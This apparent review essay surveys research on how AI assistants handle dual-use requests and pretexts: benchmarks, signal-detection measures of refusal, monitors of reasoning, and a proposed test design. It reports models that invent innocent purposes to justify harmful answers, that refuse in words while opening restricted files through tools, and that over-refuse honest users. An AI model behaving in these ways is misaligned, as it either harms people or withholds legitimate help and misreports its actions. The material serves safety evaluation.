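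A phishing email falls between the two. An assistant can say that the email would pretend to come from a bank and press the reader to act quickly, because banks warn their customers about these tactics. If the assistant also described what each sentence would say, the user would only have to write the sentences out. A good test is whether someone could reconstruct the missing part from the description. When the missing part is a single figure, such as a quantity, the assistant can't describe it without revealing it, so it can only say that the answer would have included a figure.

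If local law forces the assistant to leave something out, OpenAI's rules require it to tell the user what type of information it removed and why, without revealing the information. The same approach would give most users who ask about a refusal an honest explanation.

Discussing an answer can reveal it, as OpenAI's handling of its models' private reasoning shows. Some of its models reason in writing before they reply, and OpenAI hides this text from users, except perhaps in summary, partly because it may discuss possible answers that would break the rules. A model that is deciding whether to refuse may work out part of the content it then withholds, so a user who asks to see all of the reasoning could be asking for that content.

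Grading a message can mean judging how clearly it is a fraud or how well the fraud would work. A bank employee may paste in a message and ask how likely it is to be fraudulent and what gives it away. This is classification, which OpenAI permits for text that users supply. Someone else may paste in the same message and ask how convincing it is and where a reader would become suspicious. Answering that is troubleshooting, which counts as operational detail. Either user could ask for a mark out of ten. A single mark for effectiveness reveals little, but a series of marks on successive drafts can guide a writer almost as well as comments would, so the assistant has to consider them together.

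A request to improve the message is easier to judge, because the result would be a better phishing email no matter who wrote the first draft. The same applies when the user asks the assistant to write one only so that they can criticise it together. The assistant can still give a trainer who sincerely cares about quality detailed criticism of the rest of the exercise, such as whether it is fair to new staff and whether fewer clicks would show that anyone had learned to recognise a fraud.

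## Does a more abstract answer carry less risk?

Yuan and colleagues train models to give safe completions, which are often general answers. People on every side of the debate about frames rely on such answers to some degree, and in doing so they assume that an answer gets safer as it gets more general.

A more abstract answer may not carry less risk. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes several ways in which true information can be dangerous. A *data hazard* comes from specifics, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, such as using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a suitably prepared developer needs. Even public information can create an *attention hazard*, because pointing out an especially effective method saves someone who wants to do harm from searching through many others.

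Leaving out operational detail mainly addresses data hazards. How much protection that gives depends on which part of the harmful task is difficult. Someone who knows only that fission can power a bomb is still far from having one. But a dishonest employee who learns which of the company's checks nobody carries out may need no other information.

### One task with three purposes

Rheeya Uppaal and three colleagues tested the assumption in July 2026 with *OpenSafeIntent*, a collection of 805 prompts in 115 sets. Each set contains a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version.

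In the benign version of a harmless invented example, a parent asks where children tend to look for hidden birthday presents, in order to pick a better hiding place. In the malicious version, a child wants to find the presents early without anyone knowing. In the dual-use version, the question is how people find hidden presents, which either of them could ask.

GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts from topics in an existing safety dataset, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that the prompts in each set described the same task and differed only in purpose. The sets cover seven kinds of harm, including fraud, privacy and hazardous substances, and six kinds of help, such as explanation, planning and troubleshooting. Four computer science students reviewed the sets and nearly always agreed that the dual-use prompts had both an innocent and a harmful use.

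Matching the prompts in this way removes a common problem with safety tests. If the malicious prompts in a test are also more technical than the benign ones, a model may seem to respond to the user's purpose when it is really responding to jargon.

### Average safety and safety across a set

Uppaal and colleagues tested 20 models and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade each answer for harm and helpfulness. They report *mean safety*, the share of all answers that were safe, and *triplet safety*, the share of sets in which the model answered all three versions safely.

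Two models can have the same mean safety but very different triplet safety. Suppose each answers ten sets of three prompts and gives six unsafe answers in total.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers to dual-use prompts | Sets 1, 2 and 3 | Sets 1, 2 and 3 |
| Unsafe answers to malicious prompts | Sets 1, 2 and 3 | Sets 4, 5 and 6 |
| Mean safety | 24 of 30 (80%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
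| Triplet safety | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Model A has trouble with three tasks and Model B with six. A developer who saw only the averages wouldn't know that Model B's problem was more widespread.

Triplet safety can never be higher than mean safety, so it isn't surprising that all 20 models scored lower on it. Comparing models with similar mean safety is more useful. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had about the same mean safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher triplet safety.

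A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on both measures, so Uppaal and colleagues also measured *utility*, which rates an answer's helpfulness from 0 to 1 and gives unsafe answers 0. GPT-5.4 had the highest average, at 0.56, and the average across all models was 0.42. Malicious prompts lower these figures because a model can often do little for them safely, but the average for dual-use prompts alone was still only 0.48. When a model answered both the benign and the dual-use version safely, the dual-use answer was only 0.04 less useful. Most of the lost utility on dual-use prompts therefore came from unsafe answers, and very little from excessive caution.

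### Four kinds of answer

Uppaal and colleagues sorted answers to dual-use prompts into four kinds. A model could refuse, discuss the original topic at a high level, answer the original request directly, or recast the request as a safer task and answer that concretely.

A direct answer to the question about how people find hidden presents would be a room-by-room plan for searching the house. A high-level answer might say that successful finders notice which room has suddenly become off limits and wait until the adults go out. That answer contains no steps, but it gives a good plan to a child who hadn't thought of this. An assistant that recast the request would say it was going to help keep the surprise, and suggest leaving the presents with a neighbour. This advice is the most specific of the three for a parent, but it is of little use to the child.

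| Kind of answer | Share of dual-use answers | Judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| High-level, on the original topic | 22.01% | 58.14% |
| Concrete, after recasting the request | 54.18% | 18.65% |
| Direct | 21.60% | 52.06% |

Refusals were too rare to analyse. High-level answers did no better than direct ones. Uppaal and colleagues think this is because an abstract answer can keep the prompt's risky aim and still reveal mechanisms, weak points or strategy.

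Recasting was much safer but not reliably safe. Multiplying the averages suggests that, of 100 dual-use answers, roughly 13 would be unsafe high-level answers, 11 unsafe direct answers and 10 unsafe recast ones. A recast answer can still reveal harmful information. Advising the parent to avoid the top of the wardrobe because children look there first would do no harm, but a warning about which hiding places work best would tell the child where to look next.

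### What counts as unsafe

These percentages depend on the grader's criteria, and other researchers use different ones. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models handle information-seeking questions, passes answers that stay at a "conceptual, analytical, or defensive level", provided a bad actor would still have to supply all the key steps. But it fails any answer that leaves a bad actor measurably closer to their goal. A general explanation of why a certain kind of fraud works could meet the criteria for both passing and failing.

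In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI says that on dual-use subjects the assistant should leave out detailed steps and also "strategic insights" that could increase the risk of harm, so being general isn't enough to make an answer acceptable. The high-level answer about presents fails this standard because the insight is what makes it useful.

Adding a warning doesn't solve the problem either. *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research prompts, describes nine models that refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help with at least a tenth of them. These partial answers acknowledged the risk, then recommended settings or gave staged guidance. A grader that counted only acknowledgements would have missed that guidance. How dangerous the answers were is still unknown, since finding out would take a separate study of their content.

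### Did the abstraction make the answers unsafe?

*OpenSafeIntent* found that high-level answers were often unsafe. But the models chose which kind of answer to give, so this doesn't show that direct answers would have been just as safe. If the models tended to answer abstractly when a prompt seemed dangerous, high-level answers could often be unsafe even if each one was safer than a direct answer to the same prompt.

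Suppose there are 100 risky prompts and 100 mild ones, and a high-level answer is always 20 percentage points less likely to be unsafe than a direct answer to the same prompt. The models give high-level answers to 80 of the risky prompts and 20 of the mild ones, and answer the rest directly.

| | Risky prompts | Mild prompts | Unsafe overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level answers | 56 of 80 unsafe (70%) | 4 of 20 unsafe (20%) | 60 of 100 |
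| Direct answers | 18 of 20 unsafe (90%) | 32 of 80 unsafe (40%) | 50 of 100 |

High-level answers now look 10 points worse, even though choosing one reduced the risk on every prompt. The real gap was about 6 points in the same direction, so a selection effect of this size could easily explain it.

The low rate for recast answers could be misleading for similar reasons. Models may have recast mainly the requests that had an obvious safer version. The low rate also follows partly from the category's definition, since an answer belongs there only if the new task is safer than the original. If a model tried to recast a request but stayed close to the original aim, its answer might count as direct or high-level instead.

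A better experiment would have each model answer every prompt in all of these ways and compare the results prompt by prompt. Until someone does this, the most cautious conclusion is that a more general answer isn't necessarily safe. It is still unclear whether answering more generally reduces the risk, and by how much.

The grading adds more uncertainty. To check the grader, the four students rated 120 answers from one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Overall, the grader's harm scores were about as close to the students' average as a single student's were, but the grader did worse on dual-use prompts. Its typical error there was 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 0.56 for a student measured against the other three. It also rated dual-use answers an average of 0.71 points less harmful than the students did. If the students were right, the published figures understate how many dual-use answers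 were unsafe. But the students weren't specialists in the subjects, and the check doesn't show whether the grader was equally lenient towards each kind of answer.

Another weakness is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the prompts and graded the answers while also being one of the models under test. The prompts are synthetic and each stands alone, so the results don't cover what happens when someone asks for a general overview and then requests a little more detail in each message. By December 2026, developers had released newer models than any of these 20, so the exact rates are probably out of date. The argument about idea hazards doesn't depend on the model, though, and a more capable model may well be better at picking out the one insight that matters.

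### Small changes in wording

Uppaal and colleagues also compared models' answers to all five wordings of each dual-use task. On average, models answered every wording safely for 53.24% of tasks, every wording unsafely for 21.39%, and some safely and others unsafely for the remaining 25.37%. Someone who tried all five wordings would therefore have received at least one unsafe answer for nearly half of the tasks.

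Models can give different answers to exactly the same prompt, so wording may not explain all the mixed results. They usually choose each word with some randomness, which developers control through a setting called *temperature*. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, several times each. At the highest temperature tested, between 12.6% and 23.6% of prompts got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers over five attempts, depending on the model. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 4.9% to 12% did. Larsen attributes the remaining variation to tiny differences in how the hardware does arithmetic and to inconsistent grading.

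Uppaal and colleagues used the default temperature for the models they accessed through companies' services, so some of their mixed sets probably reflect chance. The comparison with Larsen's results is loose, because his prompts were plainly harmful and he sorted answers into three classes instead of two. He also found that models' answers varied more on borderline requests, which suggests that chance could matter even more for dual-use prompts. Asking each wording several times would separate the effect of chance from the effect of wording, though users get inconsistent answers in either case.

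Some models' answers varied more in usefulness than in safety. The gap between GPT-5.4's most and least useful answers within a set averaged 0.27, but only 0.08 among its safe answers, so most of its variation came from differences between safe and unsafe answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was 0.32 overall and still 0.23 among safe answers, so an honest user could get a helpful or a thin reply depending on how they phrased the question.

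### Where models failed, and whether they noticed

Models had the highest triplet safety on requests for plans and procedures, and did noticeably worse on explanation and troubleshooting. Requests for instructions look dangerous, and models have presumably had a lot of training on them. An explanation of why something fails can be just as useful to a wrongdoer without looking like instructions.

Models were most consistently safe on hate and harassment and on physical harm, and least so on hazardous substances and privacy. On hazardous substances, they gave useful answers to many dual-use prompts but often failed to stay safe across the whole set. On privacy, their answers to dual-use prompts also scored low for utility.

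A model may answer unsafely because it fails to recognise a risk, or because it recognises the risk but doesn't act on it. To tell which had happened, Uppaal and colleagues took the dual-use prompts that each model had answered unsafely and showed them to it again without its answers. They asked whether an unrestricted answer, a constrained one or a refusal would be appropriate. A model that chose the unrestricted answer had missed the risk, while one that chose either of the others had recognised it but hadn't acted on it.

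Both failures were common, and models with similar safety scores could differ considerably in the proportion of each. When asked to choose a response strategy, GPT-5.4 usually identified that it should constrain its answer. This test may overstate how often models detect a risk in normal use, because the question itself is a hint that something might be wrong.

*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) reports a similar gap in models that anyone can download. The models correctly identified a harm but still gave guidance when asked for it in 4% of cases for trafficking and 79% for surveillance. At least on some subjects, then, a model's ability to explain why something is harmful is weak evidence that it will withhold help.

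### Which part of a request changes the response

*OpenSafeIntent* keeps the task fixed and changes the purpose, while *Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) changes parts of the task itself. It divides each of 147 harmful requests into a topic, an operation and a specific detail. In a request to write a phishing email aimed at one bank's customers, for example, the topic is the phishing email, the operation is writing it, and the detail is the target.

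They then made every combination of original and altered parts. They altered the topic or operation by replacing it with something neutral, such as discussing the subject for the operation, and altered the detail by removing it. Each request linked to a relevant web page, which seven small open models could fetch with a tool. A request counted as accepted if the model called the tool.

| Version of the request | Accepted, average of seven models |
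|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% |
| Specific detail removed | 66.3% |
| Neutral topic | 70.6% |
| Neutral operation | 81.6% |
| All three changes | 86.3% |

Averaged over all combinations, changing the operation altered acceptance by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. The operation had a larger effect when the rest of the request was still harmful. Changing it alone in the original request altered acceptance by about 33 points.

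The averaged effect varied widely between models. Making the operation neutral raised acceptance by 40.1 points for one model but lowered it by 6.1 for another. Three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, also responded most to the operation.

Nawal and colleagues warn against attributing the 19 points to harmful intent or meaning alone. GPT-4o generated the altered requests, and changing the operation could also change how actionable a request was, which words it contained and how natural it sounded. They want people to write closely matched pairs of requests to separate these effects. A second model checked how GPT-4o had divided 134 of the requests and accepted all three parts in 86, but the results for those 86 were almost the same.

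Tool calls are also an imperfect measure of whether a model helped. In a third of the cases where a model called the tool for a harmful request, it also wrote a refusal in the same message, and some models that didn't call the tool gave a harmful answer from memory.

A model that accepts the neutral version more often isn't necessarily making a mistake, since discussing phishing emails is a different task from writing one. The main experiment on request parts measured only whether models fetched the page, not whether their answers to the neutral versions were safe. *OpenSafeIntent* gives some reason for concern, since explanation was one of the tasks on which models were least reliably safe. A request for an explanation may make a model less cautious, so that it explains something it should have left out.

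### Consequences for the three views

Both studies support judging the answer, because neither the purpose a user suggests nor the operation they name determines what the response will contain. But they also show that an assistant can apply this view too mechanically. If it checks only for steps, quantities and ready-to-use wording, it will pass a general answer that reveals the crucial weakness. It also has to consider what a reader would learn from the answer.

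For people who favour charity, the answer depends largely on what "abstract" means. A general account of how a fraud works is still an object-level answer, unlike an account of how newspapers report fraud. *OpenSafeIntent*'s high-level answers stayed on the topic of the request, and the benchmark wasn't designed to test quotation, fiction or debates about rules. Its results are therefore a reason to be careful with general explanations, but not to distrust a teacher who asks about news coverage. Nawal and colleagues also found that six of their seven models accepted nearly every request with a protective or educational aim, even when it shared a topic with a harmful request.

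To recast a request, the assistant has to infer the user's purpose and guess which safer task would be useful. It doesn't have to decide whether the user is honest, because a child who gets advice meant for parents gains little from it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) takes a similar approach to a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas. Claude can probably say which ones people shouldn't combine and why, but should hesitate to give detailed instructions for making the gas. The safety advice is quite specific, and a vaguer answer would protect fewer people.

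An assistant that answers a different question from the one asked may guess wrongly what the user needs. A researcher studying how children search for presents has no use for hiding places, and may not realise that the assistant has changed the question. In an OpenAI example, the assistant is open about the change, declining to explain how to build a bomb and then offering to describe how engineers approach remote activation in safe fields such as robotics. Anthropic regards deliberately vague answers as dishonest when they are meant to avoid controversy or placate someone, though it lets Claude withhold hazardous information. If the assistant says which question it is answering, the researcher can correct it, and the correction may show that a different safe answer would be more useful.

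## How well models tell a sincere frame from a pretext

An assistant that reads requests charitably has to notice when the charitable reading stops making sense, and one that infers the user's purpose has to infer it correctly. Both need to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The refusal rate on harmful requests doesn't measure this ability, because a model can raise it by refusing more of everything.

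Many models may have become safer in this way. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a comparison of 32 leading models in which the safer ones tended to refuse harmless requests more often. The correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

### Discrimination and strictness

Signal detection theory separates how well an observer can tell two things apart from how strict the observer is. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) explains that an observer reports a signal whenever the evidence passes a threshold. For refusals, each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm, and the model refuses if that amount passes its threshold. Harmful requests give more evidence on average, but the amounts for harmful and harmless requests overlap, like two bell curves of the same width with different centres.

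The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is *d′* ("d-prime"), which measures discrimination:

*d′* = *z*(share of harmful requests refused) − *z*(share of harmless requests refused)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve, so *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. A second number, the criterion *c*, gives the position of the threshold:

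*c* = −½ × [*z*(share of harmful requests refused) + *z*(share of harmless requests refused)]

A lower *c* means a stricter model. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| B | 95% | 32% | 2.11 | −0.59 |
| C | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

Model B catches more harmful requests than Model A, but it is no better at telling sincere frames from pretexts. A developer could turn A into B just by lowering A's threshold for refusal. Model C catches as many harmful requests as B without turning away more honest users than A, which A could not do at any threshold.

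If a model refuses every harmful request, *z* is infinite, so researchers usually add half a refusal to the count and one request to the total. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses this correction, and its title suggests that even a blank image can change how strict a model is.

The value of *d′* also depends on the requests in the test. Almost any model could separate bomb recipes from cake recipes. Pretexts are much harder to detect because users write them to look sincere. If a thief and a novelist send the same message and nothing else distinguishes them, *d′* is zero for every model. A high score on ordinary safety tests therefore doesn't show that a model can spot a pretext.

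### System prompts mostly change strictness

Developers can try to improve a model's judgment with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested this approach in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They wrote 72 system prompts covering eight priorities, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking about unclear ones. Ten open models answered the same 850 requests, 600 of them unsafe, under each prompt. Three commercial models answered a much smaller set.

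All 13 models were stricter when the prompt stressed refusing (average *c* = 0.30) than when it stressed answering (average *c* = 0.55). At these values, a model with average discrimination would refuse roughly 81% of unsafe requests and 7% of safe ones under the first kind of prompt, and 74% and 4% under the second. The prompts changed *d′* much less, raising it in some models and lowering it in others.

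More detailed instructions didn't help much either. Some prompts only named a priority, others added concrete conditions, and the most detailed also told the model what to do when unsure. Strictness rose at each step, but average *d′* barely changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). A developer can evidently use a system prompt to choose between the two errors, but reducing both probably takes a better model or better training.

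Scores varied widely between models, with *d′* ranging from 0.98 to 4.08. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, GPT-6 Astra came second at 3.14, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.88. Each of these three was tested on only 28 to 30 requests, so their order could easily change with a larger test.

The grading is a bigger weakness. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the replies into six types without seeing the requests. When one person checked 105 replies from the commercial models, the model's labels matched the person's 68.6% of the time, and most of the disagreements involved safe partial help. Gupta and Tanwisuth also counted such help as not refusing when they calculated *d′*. A model that left out the dangerous part of an answer therefore scored the same as one that supplied it, so the results may understate how well models trained to give safe completions discriminate.

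### What a stated purpose changes

A pretext comes from the user, rather than from the developer's system prompt. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of dual-use computer-security tasks, added four stated purposes to the same 50 tasks: a lab assignment, defensive work, an authorised security test for a client, and research on AI models.

Three of the five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and one from DeepSeek, barely changed when a purpose was stated. Claude Opus 5.5 refused every risky request with or without a stated purpose, but its rate of helping with safe tasks fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%, depending on the purpose. GPT-5.6 Terra became less cautious, and its rate of correctly refusing risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

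Ignoring an unverified claim is reasonable when anyone can make it, so the three stable models may have behaved best. Opus 5.5 seems to have treated an ordinary explanation as a reason for suspicion, which penalises honest users for explaining themselves. Terra gave the explanation too much weight. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks, but the two models need different corrections.

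The framing of a request can affect whether a model refuses far more than the subject does. *DeflectBench* (2026) tests whether models will write fallacious arguments, using seven frames around the same 80 claims. GPT-5.5 nearly always refused when the user mentioned a political campaign or announced an intention to manipulate people, but almost never refused under one frame that was more innocent. Average refusal rates stayed between 23% and 27% whether the claim was true, contested or false. Refusing someone who announces a plan to manipulate is defensible, but it stops only people careless enough to reveal their plan.

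*SciIntBench* (2026) found the same weakness when models were asked to help with research misconduct. Models refused 79.4% of the most openly worded requests but only 28.3% of the most covert ones. The covert wording resembled excuses that researchers make to themselves, so many people who use it may not think of it as a pretext.

### Models that supply their own excuse

Sometimes the user offers no frame and the model invents one. The system-prompt results contain a hint of this problem. Llama-3.3-70B had a *d′* of 2.29, while a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training it further on examples of step-by-step reasoning had a *d′* of 0.98, the lowest of all 13 models.

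In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) looked for an explanation in the reasoning such models write before they answer. They studied open models that had received extra training on harmless mathematics, science or code. Each model answered 313 plainly harmful requests with no cover story. Another model rated how harmful the answers were, and GPT-5 searched the reasoning for sentences in which the tested model reasoned its way into helping.

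The models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the extra training and to between 60% and 95% afterwards. In 20% to 60% of the unsafe cases, depending on the model, the reasoning contained at least one excuse. For instance, a model asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop assumed the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences. Others decided the question was hypothetical or for a story. The researchers checked one model's training data and found none of the phrases typical of these excuses, so the model hadn't simply copied the habit.

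The models usually recognised that the requests were harmful. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, they had already written that the request was harmful or illegal. When asked directly, they also labelled 95% to 99% of the requests unsafe, but this is weaker evidence because every request in the test was harmful, and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether the training made the models worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones or only made them more lenient.

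To test whether the excuses had any effect, Yong and Bach stopped one model at each excuse and had it write a different sentence instead. They tracked two patterns in the model's internal activity, one linked to complying and the other to perceiving harm. Across 102 cases, the excuses strengthened the first pattern and weakened the second, while the replacement sentences changed neither by much. So the excuses appear to contribute to the unsafe answers rather than just justify a decision the model has already made.

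The remedy was to add just 50 examples of careful reasoning about safety to about 1,000 science and mathematics examples. The resulting model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and reasoned as well as before. But about 37% of its safe answers still came after an excuse in its reasoning, so the training had mostly taught it not to act on its excuses.

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication by December 2026, but a separate group found much the same thing at about the same time. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave 2,000 prompts to several open reasoning models. In most of the unsafe cases (93.7% for DeepSeek-R1), the model had recognised the harm and then overridden its own judgment.

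Mao and colleagues then sorted these overrides by type. In 37% to 41% of them, the model reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent, and in more than 55% it answered with a warning attached, as if the warning made the content safe. DeepSeek-R1 therefore invented an innocent purpose in about 38% of all its unsafe answers, which is within the range that Yong and Bach found. The comparison is rough because the two groups defined excuses differently. Some prompts in the second study also came with a disguise already, and repeating a user's cover story is a different mistake from inventing one.

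Mao and colleagues also tried rewriting the faulty steps in a model's reasoning and training the model on the corrected version. For Qwen3-32B, this cut the average rate of unsafe answers across five tests from 39.8% to 6.1%, with little loss in mathematics, science or coding. The main results for both remedies don't cover harmless requests that sound dangerous, so it is unclear how the retrained models would treat a sincere novelist.

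OpenAI's rule about assuming best intentions applies to ambiguous requests, so it doesn't justify inventing an innocent purpose for a request to steal card details, which isn't ambiguous. An assistant can check whether the user or the setting suggested the innocent purpose. If neither did, the assistant shouldn't treat that purpose as a reason to provide anything it would otherwise withhold.

### Finding excuses in a model's reasoning

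A developer who can read a model's reasoning could try to catch these excuses automatically. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for testing this. It contains 1,018 pieces of reasoning, all at least partly harmful, from four open models. Each of the 56,931 sentences has one of 16 labels.

Two of the labels cover invented frames. In *constraint reframing*, the model recasts the task as hypothetical, educational, fictional or theoretical, so that the rule no longer seems to apply. In *intent rationalization*, it assigns the user an innocent motive. Each accounts for just over 1% of sentences. A third label, *intent assessment*, applies when the model considers what the user might want without settling on a justification. It is several times more common than the other two combined. A detector has to distinguish a model that is still considering the user's purpose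 from one that has settled on a convenient answer, and the sentences can look very similar.

The best simple classifiers, which read the model's internal activity, scored above 0.85 on the F1 scale at separating harmful sentences from safe ones, but 0.46 to 0.50 when they had to distinguish all 16 labels. On that harder task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, working from the text and a few examples, scored 0.56, and a small Llama model that the researchers trained on the dataset scored 0.64. These scores are averages over all the labels, so a detector with a respectable score could still miss most of the sentences that recast a request as hypothetical.

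When the detector Gemini 2.0 Flash received examples, it failed to return a usable label for 34% of sentences. Kakkar and colleagues say such failures often happened because the detector refused to process harmful text, which again confuses mentioning such text with using it.

A monitor that checks for excuses just before harmful content would usually give no warning, even if it detected every excuse there. In about 70% of the cases where a model began producing harmful content, Kakkar and colleagues found neither an excuse nor any safety concern in the preceding five sentences, though there may have been an excuse earlier.

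The labels are also less certain than the size of the dataset suggests. People labelled 691 sentences, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set. The main check on Claude's work compares how often each label appears in the two sets, so it could miss many disagreements about individual sentences.

### When the model can act

Kim (2026) found in *Same Intent, Different Actions* that a model can refuse in words while doing part of what the user asked. The study uses 52 pairs of harmful and harmless tasks in Korean, each worded in six ways: neutral, polite, indirect, urgent, citing a superior's authority, and promising that the user will take responsibility. Three Qwen3 models received every version, first as plain chat and then with simulated tools for actions such as reading files or posting notices.

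Without tools, no replies were scored as unsafe, however the request was worded. With tools, all three models broke the safety rules most often when the request was urgent.

| Model | Unsafe with tools, neutral wording | Unsafe with tools, urgent wording |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% | 15.4% |

In one case, a model told the user it couldn't carry out the request but had already opened a restricted file. Someone grading only the final message would have recorded a correct refusal.

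The evidence about urgency itself is weak. The urgent wording included an instruction to leave procedural checks until later, which encourages rule violations whatever the tone. Kim ran a second experiment without that instruction, and models still did worse with the urgent version than with a neutral one of similar length, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The models also saw a label naming the type of wording, which could have influenced them separately. None of the six wordings was a hypothetical or a story, so we can't conclude that fictional frames have the same effect on a model with tools.

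Wording affected harmless tasks even more. Qwen3-8B completed 11.5% of them when the request was neutral and 94.2% when the user promised to take responsibility. A developer who tested only one wording could badly misjudge both the model's usefulness and its safety.

### Tests that adapt to the model

Many existing tests are now too easy to show which models are better than others. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current models answer nearly everything in the classic over-refusal tests.

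Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for prompts that a given model handles correctly about half the time. Such prompts reveal the most about where the model's ability runs out. The method borrows the Rasch model from educational testing, which gives each test-taker an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *β*:

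probability of passing = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *β*))

A model has a 50% chance of passing a prompt when its ability equals the prompt's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its ability is one unit higher. Wang and colleagues set the difficulties by giving each prompt to nine reference models 40 times, and kept a prompt only if at least one model passed it between 20% and 80% of the time. If a new model is too strong or too weak for the existing prompts, a search program combines simple requests with complicating features, such as a roleplay, until it finds prompts that the model passes about half the time.

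Models are scored separately on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with zero as the reference models' average on each scale. Falcon-H1R-7B scored 3.28 on the first and −2.22 on the second, both far outside the range of the reference models. On prompts that an average reference model passes half the time, these scores mean that Falcon would refuse about 96% of the harmful requests but answer only about 10% of the harmless ones. Microsoft's phi-4 would refuse slightly fewer of the harmful requests, about 91%, but answer far more of the harmless ones, about 44%.

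The two scales use different prompts, so subtracting one score from the other wouldn't give *d′*. The method also summarises each kind of behaviour in one number, so a model that copes well with stories and badly with debates could get the same score as one with the opposite pattern.

### Tests built from the written rules

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) test whether models follow their developers' published rules. They split the rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into separate statements, had GPT-4.1 devise situations to test each one, and kept 20 prompts per statement, or 2,360 in total, which they gave to 16 models. The main score is the share of answers from a company's models that follow the company's rules, as judged by one of its own models. Anthropic scored 82%, OpenAI 76% and Google 64%.

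Guo and Wolfe's later tests of the Model Spec used simple, everyday requests. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts that drew a range of good and bad answers, so their percentages don't show how often the models break the rules in ordinary use. The rules and models are also old now. But the method can show which rule a model breaks, and a developer could use it to test a rule about quotation separately from one about dangerous instructions.

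The judges sometimes followed the wording of a rule and missed its point. OpenAI's rule on imminent danger called for a disclaimer and generic advice, so the judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. A judge this literal might also fail an assistant for quoting a slogan it was explaining, or pass one that described a fraud in careful general terms.

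### What existing tests leave out

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a benchmark of nested hypotheticals or of debates about an assistant's own rules, but several tests are partly relevant. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) has 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, including a student debating controversial issues for an ethics course, but all of the scenarios are safe, so a model that believed every frame would do very well. *Blind Refusal* tests whether models will help people get around unjust or absurd rules, and finds that they tend to refuse without considering whether the rule deserves obedience. Those rules belong to other institutions, though, and a model might treat its own rules differently.

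Other researchers have varied one thing at a time. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) includes pairs of prompts about the same event, one asking for an explanation and the other for advocacy. Zheng and colleagues gave nine models the same questions with no motive, a good one or a bad one, and *OpenSafeIntent* kept the task fixed and varied its purpose. A test of frames would have to vary the level of talk, the content and the purpose in the same test, because otherwise a model could appear to respond to one when it was responding to another.

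### A design for testing frames

Such a test could start with 40 subjects and write each of them at five levels of talk. At every level, one version would need operational detail for a full answer and the other would not. For phishing, the versions might look like this:

| Level of talk | Full answer needs no operational detail | Full answer needs the complete email |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | The warning signs of a phishing email | The email itself |
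| Hypothetical | How a bank's customers might react to such an email | What the email would say, in full |
| Nested hypothetical | A novelist in a story plans a scene about a victim | The novelist's character writes the email, in full |
| Talk about discussion | How newspapers report phishing | The same, with a new specimen |
| Debate about the rule | Whether assistants should write such emails | The same, with a complete example |

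Each version would have four variants, in which the user states no purpose, a harmful one, a legitimate one that fits the conversation, or a legitimate one that doesn't. That makes 40 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 1,600 conversations. With three wordings of each conversation and five runs per wording, a model would produce 24,000 final answers.

The last two purposes test for pretexts most directly. Both conversations would open with the same claim, such as that the user is planning a training exercise for staff, and end with the same request. Only the messages in between would differ. In one, the user keeps asking about the exercise, while in the other the questions drift towards a bank's customers. A model that responds differently to the two final requests must be using the messages in between.

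Before anyone runs a model, specialists would write down what a good answer to each conversation should include and leave out. People with different views of frames will disagree about some of these criteria, such as how much detail the consistent trainer should get. The researchers should publish results for every combination so that a reader who prefers another policy can recalculate the totals.

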